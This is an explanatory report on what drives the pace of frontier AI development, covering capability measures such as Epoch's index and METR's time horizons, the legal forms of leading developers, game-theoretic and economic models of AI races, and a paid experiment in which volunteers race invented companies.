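# What sets the pace of frontier AI development: competition, incentives and institutions

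## What the pace of AI development means and what could set it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. In 2026 these are large models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies build nearly all of them. These companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and many people, including many insiders, believe this rivalry is why the technology moves so fast. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories believe that no laboratory can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

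They may be right, but a company might also hurry because it expects huge profits with or without rivals, because chips and methods have become available, because its government fears another government, or because its founders want to build the technology. The cause matters to anyone who wants to change the pace. If competition between sellers drives it, a rule that binds all of them should slow it a good deal. If researchers would do the same work at the same rate in a public laboratory, changing who owns the laboratory would have very little effect on the pace.

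### Capability, releases and spending

The pace of AI development is best defined as how much the capability of the leading systems rises each year. People often judge it by how often new products appear or how much companies spend, but either measure can mislead.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, measures capability by combining many benchmarks (standard tests with checkable answers) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near 100%. For each benchmark, Epoch therefore fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's index score to its expected score on that test, which lets old, easy tests and new, hard ones share a scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at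 length before they answer. Epoch finds that the best score has since risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. The index's units are arbitrary, however, so gaining points twice as fast need not mean that users see twice the improvement.

The other well-known measure is the length of task a model can manage. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agents' success against the human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. For Claude Opus 4.6, released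 in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The best-known chart in the field is therefore little help in judging whether progress sped up during 2026.

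Critics also question what a horizon means. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks come only from software work. METR concedes much of this, acknowledging that its tasks are tidier than real jobs and that its human timings fit a new hire better than someone who knows the project. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further. He uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the real research tasks a model can handle are much shorter than the charts suggest, and that their length is growing more slowly. This seriously challenges the level of the estimates, but there is less doubt that capability has risen quickly on tasks that can be scored automatically.

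The number of releases is a poor guide to the pace of AI development. Epoch's table lists twelve new models for July 2026, and none beat the score of 162.5 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Some releases mostly lower the price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 5.2 points on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the previous model's cost. Spending is also an imperfect guide because it is an input, and it can grow while each extra dollar buys less progress.

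Released models can also understate progress. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader judgement was "about double", and it thought a range of 1.3 to 3 times was possible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the rate had hardly changed.

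However, a single company's pace can differ from the frontier's. On Epoch's scores for released models, Anthropic's best score rose by 15.6 points between the end of September 2025 and June 2026, while the best score from any developer rose by 12.5. Roughly a fifth of Anthropic's gain was therefore catching up with the frontier, though this fraction is uncertain because each score has an error of about three points.

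### Who the developers are

The developers differ in legal form. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Anthropic was preparing in November 2026 for what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group are parts of listed companies. The scores below are each developer's best in Epoch AI's table as of early August 2026.

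| Developer | Legal form | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a charity's control | 161.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Private company with venture investors | 157.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Listed company | 156.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Division of a listed company, Alphabet | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Private company funded by a hedge fund | 154.4 |
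| Meta AI | Division of a listed company | 154.3 |
| xAI | Part of Elon Musk's SpaceX | 153.9 |
| Tsinghua University, with the company Zhipu | University and company together | 141.3 (2025) |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | State-backed research institute | 111.7 (2023) |

Charities also build models without selling access to them. The best known is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which publishes its models for others to study. But every model that has held Epoch's record since March 2023 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. These companies sell access to their models, but they also have far more computing power than any university, so the table doesn't show how much of their lead comes from selling.

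### Competition, rivalry and the prisoner's dilemma

Market competition is rivalry between sellers for customers, revenue and investment. Rivalry is broader and includes any contest over relative position, whether the prize is a market, a military advantage, a budget or credit for a discovery. According to Axios, one OpenAI scientist compared the present situation to the Manhattan Project, which moved very fast out of fear of a German bomb rather than because of market competition.

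Competition also doesn't always lead to racing, which means speeding up because a rival may get there first. Sellers can compete on price instead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Meta released a model for repetitive work at $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill) in the same week of November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index. Engineers who spend their year making a model cheaper are responding to competition, but they may do nothing to advance the frontier.

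The standard picture of racing is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Here, two developers, A and B, each choose to go slowly or fast. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
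| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B goes slowly, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by going fast and 3 by going slowly. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by going slowly. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They each end up with 2, though both would get 3 if they both went slowly. Promising to go slowly does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise. Changing the payoffs does help, such as through a speed limit that binds every developer at once, with penalties for whoever ignores it.

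The dilemma depends on the payoff of 4 for going fast alone. If one developer's speed creates a large enough risk of catastrophe for everyone, itself included, going fast alone may be worth only 2.5. A then does best by matching B's pace. Both going slowly and both going fast are stable outcomes, and the obstacle to both going slowly is a lack of confidence in each other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Whether AI developers face a dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how dangerous they believe the technology to be, and they disagree about that.

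The payoffs in both tables could be revenue, security for two states or fame for two professors, because neither table depends on there being a market.

### Six candidate drivers

If competition between sellers were the main thing setting the pace of AI development, a developer would push hardest when another seller drew level and relax once it had a safe lead. Organisations without customers would lag even when they had the chips. Much of the reward for arriving early would be business stealing, the part of the gain that is taken from rivals and adds nothing to the total, so companies would welcome a common rule that freed them from racing. Several have said they would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. METR found that Anthropic was speeding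 up in the same months. A company stuck in a prisoner's dilemma would call for a slowdown while speeding up, but so would a company that found the call good publicity.

Expected profit could set the pace of AI development even without competition, because each month of delay postpones revenue. If profit sets the pace, investment should follow forecasts of demand and not the position of other developers, a company far ahead should keep going at full speed, and a merger of the two leaders should have little effect. However, an established seller has less reason to innovate when the new product displaces profits it already earns (the replacement effect).

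If rivalry between states set the pace, development would speed up after a foreign advance or a new defence budget, governments would press domestic companies to pool their work, and the race would continue even if each country had only one developer. American laboratories and officials do say that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Chinese developers are close enough for the worry to be sincere. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was about five points behind the record, or four to five months at the recent rate of progress.

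If the supply of inputs set the pace, developers' motives would hardly matter. The main inputs are compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems), data and technical ideas. Developers with equal inputs should advance equally, whoever owned them, and the pace should change when a new method or generation of chips arrives. Some evidence fits this view. Epoch AI finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The method also spread fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first. That short gap could mean that the technical conditions for the method were already in place, or that DeepSeek was hurrying to compete.

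The aims of founders and researchers make a less tidy explanation, but I see no reason to think it a weaker one.

If the motives of the people developing AI dominated, development would stay fast even without profit. Charities and public laboratories would go as fast as their money allowed, and researchers would leave a cautious employer for a bolder one. A company would also slow down when its own people changed their minds, whatever its rivals did. The petition counts against this explanation, since its signatories say they want a slower pace and cannot have it. But people have an obvious reason to blame their situation for their own choices, and signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

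The last candidate is AI's own contribution to AI research. If it sets the pace, progress should speed up as a developer's internal models improve, even without new rivals, money or chips, and leaders should pull away from followers because they keep their best tools to themselves. METR's work at Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Infobae reports that METR attached wide uncertainty to the 80% and treated employees' own guesses, of up to twelvefold gains in their working speed, as very weak evidence. The 80% is a share of the increase, not of the whole pace. If the rate went from 1 to 1.9, then on the simplest reading AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.9, or a little under two fifths.

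These six drivers affect the pace in two ways. Competition, profit, state rivalry and personal ambition give people reasons to push for faster development, while inputs and AI assistance determine how much progress a given effort produces. These effects multiply, so if effort doubles and the progress per unit of effort also doubles, the pace quadruples. That increase can't be divided into a percentage for each driver. It is more useful to ask how much slower development would be if one driver were absent and the others stayed the same.

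### Why the question is hard

There has been no period in which only competition, capital or technical ideas changed while the other two stayed the same. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, all three grew at the same time, and each fed the others. Success drew investors, whose money paid for chips. The chips made new methods workable, and the new methods brought in more rivals. The pace of AI development would therefore correlate closely with any one of these factors, and the correlation would not show how much that factor contributed.

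The nearest thing to an exception is the year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In Epoch AI's table, no other developer matched its score of 126.2 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 in February 2024. The best score barely moved during those eleven months, then began to climb quickly after rivals caught up. One would expect this pattern if a comfortable lead makes a developer relax, but also if OpenAI needed a year to build larger data centres and work out how to train reasoning models. The scores cover only released models, so they don't show what OpenAI had in its laboratory. OpenAI was not really alone either, since Google and Anthropic were visibly training competitors the whole time.

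Fear of rivals also keeps some of the best evidence on how much rivals matter out of public view. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason: the material "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who added that the material was commercially sensitive. There is also no comparison case, because no one has yet observed a frontier developer without rivals.

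## What formal models of AI races predict about speed

Most economic models of AI races are based on models of patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it wins the whole prize. Spending buys a firm a chance of success each month, but the date of success remains uncertain. A firm with a steady 5% chance each month should expect to wait 20 months. If three such firms search independently, the first success should take about seven months on average. A race can therefore bring an invention forward by adding more firms to the search or by making each firm try harder.

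### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had each firm pay for its whole research programme at the start. Let V be the value of the prize, h the firm's yearly rate of success, a the combined rate of its rivals and r the rate at which it discounts the future. A firm that spends x then expects a profit of

V × h / (a + h + r) − x.

In Loury's model, a new rival makes it more likely that another firm will make the discovery first, so the same spending is less likely to win anything. Once there are two or more firms in the race, each spends less when another joins. Their combined rate of success still rises, so the first discovery comes earlier.

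Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's paper, changed the timing of the bill. Their firms pay x every year until somebody wins. Leaving aside any entry cost, expected profit becomes

(V × h − x) / (a + h + r).

A new rival still lowers the firm's odds of winning, but it also ends the race sooner, so the firm pays for fewer years. The firm also has less to gain from prolonging the race. Each firm now spends more when another joins, which is the opposite of Loury's result.

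In an invented example, the prize is $120 million and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Quadrupling spending doubles the rate of success, so $4 million buys a rate of 0.2 a year and $16 million buys a rate of 0.4.

| | Paid at the start: spending per laboratory | Expected wait | Paid every year: spending per laboratory | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories, one owner | $4.6 million | 28 months | $4.0 million | 30 months |
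| Two rivals | $14.8 million | 16 months | $18.2 million | 14 months |
| Three rivals | $12.7 million | 11 months | $23.9 million | 8 months |
| Four rivals | $10.7 million | 9 months | $26.9 million | 6 months |

The first two rows have the same laboratories and technology and differ only in ownership. A single owner gains nothing when one of its laboratories beats the other, so it spends only to get the prize sooner. Two rivals cut the wait by about half, because each ignores what its own success takes from the other. Loury showed that this effect, known as business stealing, makes every firm spend more than would be best for the firms as a group.

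Frontier AI developers have both upfront and ongoing costs. They commit money to a data centre before they know what their rivals will achieve, but they can cut spending on salaries and rented computing at short notice. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether an additional rival makes each existing developer spend more, though both versions of the model predict that it makes the technology arrive earlier.

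The economist Jennifer Reinganum objected that firms in these models fix their spending at the start, whereas a real firm would adjust it as the race unfolded. The single owner in the table also has no existing product, so the example leaves out the replacement effect, which could slow an established seller further. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed the many models of competition and innovation and found that each makes clear predictions, but that applying them requires knowing which model fits the market.

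A patent race fits AI rather loosely. It ends with a single invention and rewards only the winner, whereas several AI developers earn money at the same time and each AI model is a step towards the next. Many AI developers also believe their invention can hurt them, which can't happen in a patent race.

### When the invention could ruin everyone

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built that danger into the first well-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes and extends their model. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build the technology without precautions. It gives up some of that speed for safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. A team can improve its odds of winning by cutting precautions, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs. How hard they compete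 depends partly on enmity, or how much each team minds another team winning.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction of that total into speed. In this model, breaking up a developer would therefore bring AGI forward even if the industry gained no chips.

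In the model, firms also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In another invented example, five equal firms compete for a prize of 100, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which nobody gets the prize and every firm loses 50. Each firm in the race has an expected gain of 12 (a fifth of 60) and an expected loss of 20, for a net of −8. If one firm withdraws while the others carry on and the danger stays the same, it expects −20, so it does better by staying in. With two firms, each would expect +10. The critical number is three, where the expected gain and loss cancel out.

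*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" of conditions in which firms deploy AGI as fast as they can despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The example above helps to explain why. If the loss rises from 50 to 500, everyone's prospects become far worse, but the loss also falls on a firm that stays out, so the advantage of taking part is still 12.

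This argument depends heavily on the danger staying the same when one firm leaves. If leaving cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 30%, a firm facing a loss of 50 would reduce its expected loss by only 5 and would still prefer to race. A firm facing a loss of 500 would reduce its expected loss by 50 and would leave. A worse catastrophe therefore discourages racing mainly among firms that think their own speed adds to the danger.

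Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but that the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, since each firm can put them toward both speed and precautions. In that case, a limit on chips would slow development without necessarily making it safer.

### How Gan puts months on the effect

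None of these models estimates how much faster rivals would go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates this in months for a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three laboratories each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do.

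In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one of the three laboratories destroys the value of them all. Safety research accumulates knowledge that makes later models less dangerous, so in the baseline each month of delay lowers the total hazard. (The total is the sum of the monthly hazards, so 1% a month for a year makes 0.12, or a probability of about 11%.) If safety research produced no such knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and the laboratories would have no reason to slow down, with or without rivals.

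Taking one more month reduces the value of a laboratory's expected earnings in two ways. Profits that arrive a month later are worth 0.25% less, and the laboratory may lose the contest for commercial leadership. If the three laboratories are level, each has a one-in-three chance of leading, and in the baseline a month's head start raises that chance by about 1.7 percentage points. The leader's prize is worth three times what each laboratory earns whether or not it leads, so losing 1.7 points lowers expected earnings by 2.5%. In total, the month costs the laboratory 2.75% of its expected earnings.

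The benefit of the month is smaller for one laboratory than for the industry. Its research produces a third of the hazard, so by slowing down alone it removes a third of what all three would remove by slowing down together. The month is therefore worth taking alone only if the reduction from all three slowing down would be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

In general, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if the hazard saved exceeds

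Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, π the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ (kappa) the strength of the contest, meaning how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning. With three laboratories, r at 0.25%, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, these values give 0.75% plus 7.5%. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 0.75%, and the other 0.50 arises because each laboratory ignores the hazard it imposes on the other two. The 7.5% comes from business stealing, since a head start reduces rivals' odds of winning.

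If a common rule slows all three laboratories together, their odds of winning don't change, and together they bear the whole hazard. They would therefore accept any month of delay that saved more than 0.25%, which is 1/33 of what a racing laboratory requires.

The table gives the consequences in Gan's baseline. The 37-month figure follows from his formula for arrival dates but does not appear in his paper.

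| | Compute put into capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five rivals | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three rivals | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two rivals | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three rivals, each counting all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three laboratories with no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

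The research shares fall far more steeply than the takeoff period lengthens. In this model, halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months, partly because research has diminishing returns and compute keeps growing. Gaining a few years therefore requires extreme cuts. A milder common rule that allows at most 12 months of extra time would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

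Gan's headline figure for competition depends on which of two forces is removed first, the contest for the prize or the shared hazard. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the shared hazard first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The two shares differ because the forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard reacts three times as strongly to anything it can gain from speed, including the prize. Gan therefore also reports the average of the two shares, about 65%.

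The order matters less for the pace itself. Racing is 51 months faster than the common rule, and the contest accounts for 37 of those months if it is counted first and 32 if it is counted second. Either way, it explains between 60% and 75% of the extra speed, provided the baseline is right.

### What the calibration assumes

The baseline is the weak point, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving them. He assumed that racing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research, then adjusted κ until three rivals in his model would choose that share. At that speed, a month of delay cuts the hazard by 8.3%. Discounting and shared hazard justify giving up a month of delay that cuts it by 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5 percentage points.

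The calibration counts any other reason to arrive early as commercial competition. A founder who wants to see the technology built, or a board that fears China, would also push research up to 50%, and the commercial contest would look stronger as a result. Gan acknowledges that his choice of racing speed largely determines the contest's share of the 8.3%. His calculation supports the claim that something beyond impatience and shared hazard must be pushing laboratories that move this fast despite so much danger, but it can't show that this is competition for customers.

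The result also depends on how dangerous full speed is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a month is worth only 1.7% of hazard at the racing speed. The contest then explains 69% or 20% of the gap in risk, depending on the order, and 44% on average. If the chance is below about 11.8%, the laboratories would put at least half of their compute into research even if arriving early won them nothing. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of catastrophe are between 5% and 10%, and reasonably argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher. But a laboratory's behaviour depends on what its managers believe. If they think the danger is 10%, the model can explain their speed without a contest, although they would still go faster than a common rule would allow.

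The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50% research a stable choice. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so spending longer at each stage adds more exposure. A laboratory whose rivals put half their compute into research would then do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it could. The calibration fails too if the chance of catastrophe stays above about 49% after a one-year pause for safety research, or if more than 79% of the hazard comes from having powerful models in use rather than from training stronger ones. Competition still matters in short takeoffs. When Gan keeps κ at its baseline value and shortens the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months, the laboratories put the maximum 95% of their compute into research.

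Gan predicts that each laboratory races harder as it faces more rivals. This depends on his assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays constant as laboratories join, so each is responsible for a smaller part. If each new laboratory instead adds its own full hazard, the part of the calculation that reflects competition peaks at three laboratories, and each may then slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

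### One laboratory's restraint and open publication

A laboratory that slows down alone achieves little in Gan's model. If it cuts research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By his formula for arrival dates, they still finish in about 20 months, two months later than before. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop just over a quarter as large as the one a common rule achieves.

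Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a credible commitment to go slower leads rivals to slow down too. Gan's algebra suggests that this depends on the size of the prize. Among N evenly matched laboratories, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps whatever the outcome, and by speeding up if it is less. His baseline has three laboratories and a prize of three times that amount, which is exactly at the threshold, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

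In Gan's model, when safety research becomes 25% more productive, racing laboratories raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which offsets about a quarter of the safety gain. Audits like those in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September 2026, could lower risk in the model but would not slow the race.

Gan's most surprising result is that open publication slows the race. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of what it added to shared knowledge. They would settle at the same pace as under the common rule. However, he defines the shared frontier by the laboratories' average research effort, so pooling three sets of findings doesn't itself speed up research in the model, though it might in practice. Real releases also come with a delay, companies keep some work private, and foreign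 rivals can read whatever the others publish.

### When rivals slow down without a government

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it, so none can offer to slow down for as long as the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes such offers possible by letting two firms change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and the risk may grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

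Whether the firms race depends on the hazard. Racing is the only stable outcome in which each firm responds only to the current state of play when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only such outcome when it is high. At intermediate levels, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. This middle case resembles the assurance game.

Suppose two evenly matched firms would see their profits grow by 6% a year if they raced, and safety advances at half their top speed. If they slowed to the pace of safety, their profits would grow by 3% a year with no danger. Both would prefer the slower pace only if racing carried a hazard of more than 3% a year. Below that, they would choose to race even if they could sign a binding contract to slow down, so rivalry would not be the reason for their speed.

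Above that line, each firm must still resist the temptation to break away. In the pacing outcome, a firm that falls behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then waits until its rival or safety catches up. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But a race is still possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms' top speed.

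Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new capability for a fixed time before they deploy it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the more it gains by breaking away. METR's look at Anthropic's unreleased models showed that AI companies do have such a delay.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model of how far rivals advance before they stop. Two firms advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes from development, so it ends when development does. At each point, a firm weighs the percentage increase in profit from advancing a little further against the danger of doing so.

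Competition affects when a firm stops by changing how much its profit rises when it advances. In Fudenberg and Koh's leading example, firms divide a prize according to how advanced they are. In one simple version, a month's progress raises a firm's profit by 10% times the share of the prize it doesn't yet hold. A firm level with its rival holds half the prize, so it gains 5% and would stop when the hazard reached 5% a month. A firm with 90% of the prize gains only 1% and would stop when the hazard reached 1%. In the general model, the technology always goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and no further than a firm would go if it expected a level rival to stop at any moment. If a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage a firm gains by advancing, these two limits coincide, and two competitors would stop where a monopolist would.

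The upper limit holds because a firm that stops there knows that the other will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too. If firms are too slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes. When each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, every outcome is a race to disaster. With more trust, stopping immediately becomes possible. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make things worse at first, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

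### Waiting for a rival to go first

Rivalry can also make a firm hesitate. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a new AI system immediately or test it and decide later. The firm that releases first gains a larger market share. But if its system proves unsafe, the firm is liable for part of the harm, and the failure also gives the market information about the rival's system, because the two systems are similar.

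A firm may therefore wait for its rival to release first and learn from the result. Choi and colleagues compare what competing firms do with what would maximise their joint profit. When systems are only moderately likely to be unsafe, competing firms release too early. When the risk is higher, too few release early, because each hopes to learn from the other. When it is higher still, nobody releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. Premature release is more likely when the two systems are similar, because a firm whose system turns out to be safe will probably face a safe competitor too, and will wish it had released first.

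Sometimes the firms could either both release early or both wait, and each releases early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A binding delay would then require little sacrifice, since neither firm would want to release early if it knew the other would wait.

However, this model is about release dates. A company that holds a product back can keep improving it in private, so a late release doesn't necessarily mean slower progress at the frontier. The advantage of going first could affect development more directly. Choi and colleagues point out that early users supply data for improving a model, that customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has learned their habits, and that better internal models help a company build the next one. If these effects are strong, a month's lead is valuable and κ is large, but a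 lead may be worth much less if a follower such as DeepSeek can reproduce a new method within a few months.

### What the models can't show

Most of the predictions depend on the value of a month's lead, which nobody has measured. Estimating it would require evidence on how market shares and profits change when one developer overtakes another, and on how long a lead lasts. Gan chose κ to reproduce a speed he had already assumed, so it can't substitute for such an estimate.

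The models also include very little about where money and chips come from. Compute grows at a fixed rate in Gan's model, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms have a fixed top speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show what happens when more firms share the same resources. In reality, competition may lead investors to fund more data centres, which would make its effect on speed larger than Gan calculates. But if chip factories are already at full capacity, more competition may only raise chip prices, and its effect would be smaller.

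Most of the firms in these models are identical and pursue only their own profit. The models leave out chief executives who would accept a loss to keep the technology safe and researchers who would resign if their company slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to the United States and China. Gan's calculation would be the same for three government ministries competing for a budget, if a month's lead improved a ministry's chances as much as it improves a firm's.

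## Experiments and simulation games in which people race

In race models, firms work out their best response to a rival and carry it out. Real people may not do this, so economists test it by paying volunteers to play a simplified race. The economists can set the prize, the risk and the rules, which nobody can do with real AI companies. But the volunteers are usually students or online workers with a few pounds at stake.

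### A race between two invented companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each ran a company in a technology race against one other volunteer. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward by one step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

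Players also earned a small number of points in each round. If both moved safely, each earned 1 point, and if both moved unsafely, each earned 2. If only one player moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6.

Unsafe moves raised the risk of a setback at the end of the race, which would wipe out everything the player had earned in it. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had moved unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had moved unsafely in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

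Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. The table shows how often they made unsafe moves from the second round on, alongside what two players could expect to earn if both stuck to one kind of move.

| Maximum risk | Share of unsafe moves | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
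| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two predictions before collecting data, and their results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict unsafe play.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members moved unsafely more often. However, 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the researchers ran the groups months apart. In regressions that allow for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The 10% group averaged 1.32 steps a round and the other two groups 1.28, so a ninefold increase in the maximum risk came with a slowdown of only about 3%.

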